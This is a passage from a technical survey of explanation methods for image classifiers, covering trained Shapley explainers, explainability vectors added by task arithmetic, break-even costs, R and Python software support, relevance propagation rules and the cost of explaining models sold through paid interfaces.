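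These tests don't show how close the maps are to the Shapley values. On three tabular datasets, where Jethani and colleagues could measure this, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. These figures exclude the evaluations used to train FastSHAP.

### Learning from noisy estimates

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) did count them in *Stochastic Amortization*. They also use a simpler method, in which they run KernelSHAP briefly on each training image and train the explainer to predict the inaccurate results.

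This works because random errors cancel out. Let a be the true Shapley value, a + e the noisy estimate and p the explainer's prediction. The squared error, averaged over the noise, is

E[(p − a − e)²] = (p − a)² − 2(p − a) · E[e] + E[e²]

If the estimates are right on average, E[e] is zero and the middle term vanishes. The last term doesn't depend on p, so the error is smallest at p = a, just as it would be with perfect labels. If the estimates are too high by b on average, the minimum moves to a + b, and more data won't correct this shift.

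In the dog example, one random ordering gives an estimate of 0.00, 0.01 or 0.25 for the sky, whose true value is 0.045. Predicting 0.045 still gives the smallest average squared error against these estimates, because it is their mean over all six orderings.

Covert and colleagues train the explainer on only one noisy estimate per image, so it has to average out the noise across similar images. If it memorized every estimate, it would reproduce the noise.

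They tested this on a vision transformer with 196 patches, using KernelSHAP runs with a million samples as the reference. This is a much harder test than comparing Shapley estimators on 14 to 16 regions, as other researchers did. Even when trained on estimates from only 512 samples, the explainer produced maps that were clearly more accurate than those estimates. Overall, its error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, about ten times as many as the training estimates used.

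To keep total computation equal, KernelSHAP used 2,440 samples per image, while the explainer learned from estimates based on 2,257 samples per image. Training the explainer took as much computation as the remaining 183. The explainer had lower error than KernelSHAP for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images. Training one can therefore be worthwhile even if no more images need explaining, because it combines information across images. FastSHAP reached similar accuracy with the same total computation.

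Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* why the two approaches perform alike. Both fit a network to Shapley values and differ mainly in how they measure the distance between prediction and target. Their own version, SimSHAP, estimates the values of 256 regions from eight coalitions at a time, far too few for a usable map. But it repeats this 500 times for each of 50,000 small training images, using 200 million masked images in total. On this dataset, SimSHAP scored 0.757 on insertion and FastSHAP 0.748, a negligible difference, but SimSHAP took 324 minutes to train and FastSHAP took 98.

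Covert and colleagues confirmed that training on estimates from a biased estimator, SGD-Shapley, produces a poor explainer. They also warn that training may fail if the estimates are too noisy, and that it is hard to know in advance how many samples a given accuracy requires. More reliable estimates don't guarantee a very accurate explainer. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) trained an explainer for text classifiers on estimates chosen for their reliability. Its explanations were more faithful to the classifier than those from KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful than those from methods that require more computation.

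Storing the estimates in advance also helps with very large models. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains models that process images and text together. Drawing new coalitions at every training step would take too much computation for these models, so the paper computes one set of KernelSHAP estimates and trains the explainer on them.

### Adding the ability to explain to another model

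An explainer for one classifier doesn't automatically work for the next. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, propose a way to avoid training a new one. *Task arithmetic* treats a skill as a difference between two sets of weights, which one can add to a third. They use CLIP and give it the category names as text descriptions:

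1. Fine-tune CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs.
2. Fine-tune a second copy to classify the same photographs and also to reproduce their KernelSHAP maps. It scores each of 49 patches by comparing it with the category's name.
3. Subtract the first model's weights from the second's. The result is the *explainability vector*.
4. Add 0.7 times this vector to the weights of a CLIP model that someone has fine-tuned for another task, such as recognizing traffic signs.

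The altered model outputs a prediction and a map in a single pass. Across ten new datasets, its average accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 89.0% before the change. To test the maps, Yoshikawa and colleagues compared their ten highest-scoring patches with those from a KernelSHAP run with 500 samples on the unaltered model. They measured overlap in the same way as Tan and colleagues did for LIME's superpixels:

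| Source of the map | Overlap | Shared patches out of 10 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on KernelSHAP maps of the new dataset | 0.328 | 4.9 |
| Model with the added vector | 0.279 | 4.4 |
| Another KernelSHAP run, 1,000 samples | 0.233 | 3.8 |
| Another KernelSHAP run, 500 samples | 0.211 | 3.5 |
| Model without the vector | 0.076 | 1.4 |

The reference is very noisy. A second run of the same method reproduces only 3.5 of its ten top patches, when two random lists would share about two.

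A control experiment makes the vector's lead over KernelSHAP less impressive. Yoshikawa and colleagues trained another vector on maps shuffled among the ImageNet photographs, so each image was paired with a different image's explanation. On a nearly identical set of datasets, this vector still reached an overlap of 0.264. Much of the overlap must therefore come from general tendencies, perhaps a preference for the middle of the picture, rather than from the content of each image. The correct maps mattered more for finding the single most important patch, where training on shuffled maps gave only 57% of the improvement that the correct maps gave.

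Other tests do suggest that the maps follow the model. Yoshikawa and colleagues made images that each contained a handwritten digit and a piece of clothing, and added the same vector to a digit classifier and a clothing classifier. For the digit classifier, 57% of the top patches were on the digit, compared with 15% expected by chance, and for the clothing classifier, 92% were on the clothing, compared with 22%. They also tested faithfulness to the altered model on ordinary datasets by hiding and revealing patches, and the maps did at least as well as KernelSHAP with 500 samples in 36 of 40 comparisons.

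### How many explanations repay the training

The altered model took an average of 0.39 milliseconds per image, and KernelSHAP with 500 samples took 257. Yoshikawa and colleagues caution that they measured these averages under different conditions. They timed the altered model on large batches, using a stand-in model of the same design, but ran KernelSHAP on one image at a time. KernelSHAP was about 660 times slower, which is more than its 500 evaluations would suggest, so the gap partly reflects these different conditions.

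Whether such a speedup is worth the training depends on the number of images. Training pays for itself after

n = (cost of training) / (saving per explanation)

Producing the KernelSHAP maps for 1.28 million ImageNet photographs took an estimated 91.4 hours on one graphics processor, and training the two models took another 9.0, for a total of 100.4 hours. Each explanation then takes 0.00039 seconds instead of 0.257, so the break-even point is about 1.41 million explanations. If ten target models share the vector, the break-even point is about 141,000 explanations per model. A service that explains one image per second would reach that number in 1.6 days, but would need 16 days if there were only one target model.

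Better batching would hardly change this result, because KernelSHAP also produced the training maps. If its 500 evaluations each took 0.39 milliseconds, both the training maps and the explanations for users would take less time, and the break-even point would be about 1.45 million explanations. Faster evaluations can't bring it below 1.28 million, because a map takes as long to make for training as for a user. Using fewer training images would save the most time. Covert and colleagues needed at most 10,000, though for a single classifier.

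*Learn to Rank* (2026) reports break-even points for AHA, another trained explainer, against several slower methods for vision transformers. The FastSHAP figures below follow from the times that Jethani and colleagues report:

| Trained explainer | Cost of training | Alternative | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP, Imagenette | 146 minutes | KernelSHAP | 134 images |
| FastSHAP, CIFAR-10 | 694 minutes | KernelSHAP | 1,500 images |
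| AHA | 4.5 hours on four processors | MDA | 1,190 images |
| AHA | 4.5 hours on four processors | ViT-CX | 19,190 images |
| FastSHAP, Imagenette | 146 minutes | Integrated Gradients | 170,000 images |
| FastSHAP, Imagenette | 146 minutes | Grad-CAM | 560,000 images |
| Explainability vector | 100.4 hours | KernelSHAP, 500 samples | 1.41 million images |

The break-even point of 134 favors the trained explainer because KernelSHAP was unusually slow in that test, at 65 seconds per image. With the default of 2,440 samples for 196 regions, this works out to 27 milliseconds per evaluation. Chen and colleagues needed about 2 milliseconds for a larger network on a newer processor. A well-batched KernelSHAP could raise the break-even point roughly tenfold, which would still be low for a busy service.

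The last two FastSHAP rows are less encouraging. Someone with access to the weights can use Grad-CAM immediately, so training an explainer to save time makes sense only for hundreds of thousands of images. Their main reason to train one is to get a different kind of explanation.

Training also requires enough processor memory to hold the explainer, the surrogate, and the activations for the explainer's backward pass at the same time. FastSHAP outputs a map for every category at once, so with 196 regions and ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it would output 196,000 scores per image.

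### Errors on unfamiliar images

A trained explainer can be wrong without any visible sign. An explainer trained on photographs of dogs and churches still outputs a map when given an X-ray, and that map may look plausible. With sampling methods, noise shows up as differences between runs, but a trained explainer gives the same map every time for the same input, so rerunning it doesn't reveal errors.

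A few evaluations of the classifier can catch some errors. Two evaluations are enough to check that the attributions have the right sum, but this check is useful only before step 3 of FastSHAP's training procedure, which forces the sum to be right. A correct sum doesn't prove that the individual scores are correct. Hiding the highest-scoring regions and measuring how the classifier's output changes is a better test, and Yoshikawa and colleagues recommend checks of this kind.

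*Selective Explanations* (2024) goes further and uses the fast map as a starting point for sampling. It first detects images for which the explainer is likely to do badly. For these, it also runs a sampling method and combines the two results:

combined attribution = w · (fast attribution) + (1 − w) · (sampled attribution)

Suppose the fast attribution of a region is off by 0.02, while the sampled one is right on average but has a typical error of 0.03. The best weight for the fast attribution is w = 0.03² / (0.02² + 0.03²) = 0.69, and the combined result has a typical error of 0.017, less than either alone. If the fast attribution is off by 0.10 instead, its best weight drops to 0.08, and the combined result comes almost entirely from the sampled attribution.

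The difficulty is choosing w without knowing the error. *Selective Explanations* tunes the combination to match high-quality explanations, so the combination can be wrong on images unlike those used for tuning. The detector can also fail on unfamiliar images. Extra computation at the time of use increases the number of images needed to break even. Refining AHA's maps in three additional steps raises its break-even point against ViT-CX from 19,190 images to 51,760.

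### Whether a trained explainer is still model-agnostic

FastSHAP is model-agnostic by Koenen and Wright's definition, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Jethani and colleagues also call it model-agnostic, and their experiments on tabular data include ensembles of decision trees, which have no gradients. Zhang and colleagues, however, discuss it among model-specific methods and write that it uses the model's internal structure.

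A hospital could therefore train an explainer for a diagnostic product whose weights it can't see. With a surrogate, the hospital would need only one thing from the product, its outputs for a large set of complete images. It would also need the expertise to train both the surrogate and the explainer.

The trained explainer is still tied to one classifier. Engineers who replace the model can keep the procedure, as Ribeiro and colleagues wanted, but they have to repeat the training. Until they do, the explanations will still describe the old model. If the classifier changes every week, the explainer has to reach the break-even point within the number of images it explains in a week.

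The explainability vector avoids repeated training, but it is model-specific. It requires the target model's weights, and the target must come from the same CLIP checkpoint and still classify by comparing images with category names. It also changes the model it explains, so Yoshikawa and colleagues advise against using it where a model must stay unchanged, for example because a regulator has certified it, and suggest external methods such as KernelSHAP instead.

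A separate explainer learned only from the ImageNet classifier's maps. Given the new category names but no further training, it reached an overlap of 0.247 on the ten new datasets, not far below the added vector's 0.279. It does not change the classifier and takes about 0.8 milliseconds per image, including the prediction. But it receives no information about the classifier it is explaining, so it gives the same map for two classifiers that sort the same photographs into the same categories, even if one relies on the boat and the other on the water.

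## Which models the available software can explain

A masking program can explain any model that returns an output. A gradient or relevance method also needs software that can handle the particular network, so the case for model-specific methods depends partly on what software is available.

### The gap in R

Koenen and Wright wrote innsight to fill a gap in the software for R, a language popular with statisticians. R users had iml and DALEX, two packages for model-agnostic explanation, but all the packages for gradient and relevance methods were for Python. Most of them also supported only one library for building neural networks:

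| Python package | Networks from | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| innvestigate | Keras | Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| deeplift | Keras | DeepLIFT |
| Captum | PyTorch | Gradients, DeepLIFT, some relevance rules |
| zennit | PyTorch | Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| shap | Keras and PyTorch | Shapley values |

The gap was mainly one of convenience, since R can run Python code through a package called reticulate. Koenen and Wright used reticulate to compare innsight with the five Python packages, but they had to set up three separate Python installations because the packages needed conflicting versions of other software.

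Python users have to combine tools too. For their benchmark of 13 methods, Nishankar and colleagues took the gradient and masking methods from Captum, took Grad-CAM from the pytorch-grad-cam package, and wrote their own code for methods that use a transformer's attention.

### How innsight computes relevance

Innsight converts the network, runs the chosen method and plots the result. To convert the network, it reads the layers into a list and builds a copy in torch, the R counterpart of PyTorch. Each layer of the copy has its own rules for the backward pass.

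Captum, zennit and shap attach *hooks* to the original network, so they don't need a copy of it. Hooks are small functions that change how a layer computes its gradient. R's torch package had no such hooks when Koenen and Wright wrote innsight.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers, shows what these rules do. In its simplest version, input i of a layer receives the relevance

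Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ · wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to neuron j, zⱼ is the sum that neuron j computes from its inputs, and Rⱼ is that neuron's relevance. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to the sum.

Take the tiny network that illustrated the backward pass, with x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a score of 20:

1. Only h₁ contributes to the score, so it receives all 20.
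2. The value of h₁ is 5, made up of 6 from x₁ and −1 from x₂.
3. x₁ therefore receives 6/5 · 20 = 24, and x₂ receives −1/5 · 20 = −4.

The two add up to 20. They also equal the derivatives, 8 and −4, multiplied by the inputs. The simple rule always gives these products if max(0, ·) is the network's only activation function.

The division produces very large values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron's inputs contribute 5 and −4.99, their sum is 0.01, and the inputs receive 500 and −499 times the neuron's relevance. A common variant adds a small number to the denominator. With innsight's default of 0.01, the factors fall to 250 and −249.5, but the inputs together receive only half of the neuron's relevance.

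DeepLIFT works similarly but passes back the difference between the outputs for the image and a baseline. In the saturation example, f(x) = min(x, 1), the input differs from the baseline by 2 and the output by 1. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of 0.5 in place of the derivative, so x gets an attribution of 0.5 · 2 = 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same result but needs several backward passes. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over several baselines to approximate Shapley values.

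### Networks that innsight can convert

Innsight copies the entire network, so it needs an equivalent for every layer, even one that only rearranges numbers. It supports fully connected and convolutional layers, pooling, batch normalization, the common activation functions, and layers that add or join the outputs of other layers. It doesn't support attention layers, so it can't convert a vision transformer.

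Whether innsight can convert a network also depends on the library it comes from. Many networks, such as ResNet-50, have *skip connections*, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output. Innsight can convert such networks from Keras, including the skin-lesion network in Koenen and Wright's paper. From torch, it accepts only networks whose layers form a single chain. A user should therefore be able to convert a Keras version of ResNet-50 but would have to write out the layers of a torch version by hand.

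Version 0.4.0 partly removes this restriction. According to the changelog on R-universe, a site that distributes R packages, it adds functions for plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines. These functions run on any differentiable torch model without conversion, but they do not cover LRP or DeepLIFT. Version 0.3.2, the March 2025 release that Koenen (2025) describes in *innsight*, lacks the new functions.

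Innsight also offers LIME and Shapley values through two other R packages, but only for models with a single input layer and a single output layer. These functions can't explain the skin-lesion network, which takes a photograph and ten patient variables through separate input layers, but LRP can. This is a limit of the software, since a masking method could hide part of the photograph and some of the patient variables at once. Koenen and Wright name occlusion and RISE as possible additions. The version they describe also runs only on CPUs.

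### Default settings and disagreements between packages

Innsight by default uses 50 noisy copies of the image for SmoothGrad, 50 steps for Integrated Gradients, and at most 100 baselines for DeepSHAP. These numbers are moderate and users can raise them, but the default baseline may matter more.

Unless the user supplies a baseline, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the image with an input of zeros, which is a black image if the colour values run from 0 to 1. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) tested a black baseline on small photographs and found that black pixels received little attribution even where they seemed important. More integration steps would not have corrected this, but dark pixels received much more attribution when 1,000 random training images were used as baselines.

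Packages can also give different results for the same method. Koenen and Wright compared them on 1,600 small, untrained networks. Most results agreed to within a millionth, but the packages handled some details differently. In a network with one input of 1, a weight of 1 and a constant of −0.25, innsight gives the input a relevance of 0.75 under one LRP rule, while innvestigate gives it 1. Koenen and Wright suspect that innvestigate includes the negative constant in a sum that should contain only positive terms. Someone who reports an LRP map therefore needs to name the rule and the package.

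### Newer architectures

Attention is difficult for relevance methods because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. For each patch, the network computes *attention weights*, which determine how much information to take from every other patch, and multiplies them by that information. A relevance method must therefore divide the relevance between the weights and the information, whereas in a convolutional layer the weights are fixed after training, so all the relevance can go to the inputs.

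AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, splits the relevance of a product equally between the two factors being multiplied. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, each factor receives 1. AttnLRP also uses a linear approximation of *softmax*, which turns raw scores into attention weights that add up to one.

Nishankar and colleagues tested ResNet-50, the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16, and six newer transformers that change how attention works. Swin, for example, computes attention within small windows, and EfficientViT replaces softmax with a linear formula that takes less compute. AttnLRP's software has specific rules only for ViT-B/16. It could only apply generic rules to the six newer transformers, so Nishankar and colleagues left those results out. Captum's version of LRP did not run on the newer transformers because each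 family contains parts it doesn't support.

The table shows which methods were applicable. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers to trace which image patches contribute to the prediction.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Six newer transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
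| AttnLRP, attention rollout | No | Yes | No |
| Occlusion, RISE, LIME | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The missing support therefore affects relevance and attention methods, while ordinary gradients work on all eight networks. The gap may be temporary, since someone could write the missing rules for windowed or linear attention. Until then, users of these networks have to choose another method.

A method that runs on a new architecture may still work badly on it. Grad-CAM needs a suitable layer, usually the last feature map. In ViT-B/16, the final prediction uses only one extra token, which collects information from the patches. The last layer's patch outputs therefore receive no gradient, so Grad-CAM would produce an empty map from them. Nishankar and colleagues followed the standard practice of using an earlier step in the last block.

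Grad-CAM found the object in 98% of photographs on ResNet-50 but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, where a random pixel scored 61%. EfficientViT-B2 has a feature map that Grad-CAM can use, but Nishankar and colleagues attribute the drop to linear attention, which lets every position in the map draw on the whole image, so a high value no longer marks where the object is. Integrated Gradients, which also uses the model's internals, scored 90% on EfficientViT-B2, as did LIME, so the problem was with Grad-CAM rather than with using internals in general.

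The ranking of methods on one network had an average correlation of only 0.35 with the ranking on another. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was 0.17. The networks also differ in size, so architecture may not be the only cause. Still, a good result on ResNet-50 is weak evidence that a method will work on a newer transformer.

### Pipelines with a part that has no gradient

Gradients also fail when part of a system isn't differentiable. For example, a decision tree might output 0.8 if its input is greater than 1, and 0.2 otherwise. The output is flat on both sides of the jump, so the derivative there is zero even though the input determines the prediction.

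Chen, Lundberg and Lee built an image classifier with this problem. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, removed its last layer, and fed the 100 outputs of the remaining network into *boosted trees*, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The combined model was 99.8% accurate at detecting whether a digit was a zero.

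To explain the whole pipeline, they extended DeepSHAP into a method called G-DeepSHAP:

1. Compute the Shapley values of the trees' 100 inputs, which is fast for decision trees.
2. Divide each value by the difference in that input between the image and a baseline image.
3. Use these ratios to start DeepLIFT's backward pass through the convolutional network.
4. Repeat this for other baseline images and average the results.

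In a simplified pipeline with two pixels, the network computes h = 2x₁ + x₂, and the tree outputs 0.8 if h is greater than 1 and 0.2 otherwise. Both pixels are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image, so h rises from 0 to 3 and the output from 0.2 to 0.8. The attribution to h, the tree's only input, is the full increase of 0.6. Dividing it by the change in h gives a ratio of 0.6/3 = 0.2. The pixels contribute 2 and 1 to the change in h, so their attributions are 2 · 0.2 = 0.4 and 1 · 0.2 = 0.2.

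The exact Shapley values are 0.6 and 0. The first pixel alone raises h to 2, which is enough to change the tree's output, while the second raises it only to 1. G-DeepSHAP gets the right sum but divides it wrongly between the pixels because it treats the tree's jump as a straight line. Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that the method is biased and accept this in exchange for speed.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee compared G-DeepSHAP with LIME, KernelSHAP and IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. According to the 2021 preprint of their paper, they used 100,000 samples for each model-agnostic method and 100 baseline images for all methods. G-DeepSHAP was about ten times as fast as KernelSHAP, the fastest of the other three. They then replaced the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels with average values and measured the change in the prediction. G-DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP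 and LIME on this test and about as well as IME.

G-DeepSHAP's speed advantage depends on the number of samples KernelSHAP uses. The digits have 784 pixels, so 100,000 samples correspond to about 127 random orderings. If running time is proportional to the number of samples, KernelSHAP with 10,000 samples would be about as fast as G-DeepSHAP, though its maps would be noisier. The advantage should grow with larger photographs, because sampling needs more evaluations for more pixels, while G-DeepSHAP needs the same number of backward passes. Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest that KernelSHAP may have done poorly partly because the software's default settings, which include a penalty on the coefficients, distorted some of its maps.

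On balance, this experiment supports methods that use a model's internals. Saliency and Integrated Gradients need a gradient, but G-DeepSHAP can use the structure of the trees instead. It has methods for linear models, trees and neural networks. It would need a new method for a pipeline that contains a database search or a hand-written program, whereas KernelSHAP could explain that pipeline without changes.

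Chen, Lundberg and Lee also propose G-DeepSHAP for pipelines whose parts belong to different companies. In their example, a bank's model uses a credit score and a fraud score from two other firms. The bank computes how much each score contributed to its decision and sends these numbers to the firms. Each firm traces its score's contribution back to the customer data it used and returns the result, so no company has to reveal its model.

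They write that model-agnostic methods don't work in this situation because the methods need access to every model. But the methods need only the models' outputs, which the bank could get by sending altered customer records to both firms and collecting the new scores, if the firms accept such requests and the bank can afford them.

### Models behind a paid interface

The same question arises for image classifiers when a company sells predictions but keeps the model on its own servers. Customers pay for each image they send in and receive labels with probabilities. They can't run a backward pass, but they can send in masked images. They pay for every masked image, even when they send them in batches.

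Whatever the price, an explanation with 1,000 evaluations therefore costs 1,000 times as much as a prediction. At an assumed price of $1 per 1,000 images, the methods discussed so far would cost:

| Method | Evaluations | One image | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without explanation | 1 | $0.001 | $10 |
| OCCAM with ten concepts | 11 | $0.011 | $110 |
| Occlusion on a 7 by 7 grid | 50 | $0.05 | $500 |
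| KernelSHAP with a budget of 1,000 | 1,000 | $1 | $10,000 |
| LIMA with 49 regions | up to 1,660 | $1.66 | $16,600 |
| RISE | 8,000 | $8 | $80,000 |
| Ten orderings of pixel positions | 501,770 | $502 | $5.0 million |

A hospital could easily pay a dollar to examine one disputed diagnosis. At that price per image, a service that explained 10,000 images a day with 1,000 evaluations each would pay $3.65 million a year.

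A charge per image also changes which method is best. Selecting coalitions carefully hardly helps with a fast classifier on one's own computer, but with a paid interface it can save money if the selection costs less than the evaluations it avoids. Suppose a processor costs $1 an hour. The slowest ShaplEIG runs took up to 23 hours for 2,048 evaluations, so choosing the coalitions would cost $23, compared with $2.05 for the evaluations themselves. ShapleyOG was at least 233 times as fast, which would cut the $23 to about ten cents. It also needed up to half as many evaluations as its best competitor, so with a paid interface its extra computation could save more than it costs.

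LIMA, the masking method that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to reduce the number of evaluations in a different way. A plain greedy search over 49 regions tests 49 candidates in the first step, 48 in the second and so on, for a total of 1,225. LIMA builds its ranking from both ends, putting the candidates that looked least useful at the bottom, and runs 1.6 times as fast as the plain search. But each step depends on the previous one, so customers can't send all the masked images at once, as they could with RISE. Chen and colleagues timed LIMA on their own hardware, so their running times don't include delays from a remote service.

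A trained explainer could reduce the cost further. Training FastSHAP's surrogate requires the vendor's output only once per image. For the 13,394 photographs in Imagenette, those outputs would cost $13.39, about as much as 13 explanations with 1,000 evaluations each. The customer would also have to pay for the training, and the vendor's terms might forbid using its outputs to train another model.

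Apart from the cost, an interface may return less information than a masking method needs. If it lists only the five most likely labels, "dog" may drop off the list when a mask hides the head, and the customer won't know its exact probability. If it returns a single label without a probability, the method can't detect small effects. In the dog example, hiding the sky lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.89. The label would still be "dog", so occlusion would give the sky a score of zero.

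The vendor could avoid most of these costs by computing the explanation itself. A gradient map takes about as much computing time as three to five predictions. Customers would have to trust that the map came from the model they were paying for, but they could check the map by buying predictions for a few images with the highest-scoring regions masked.
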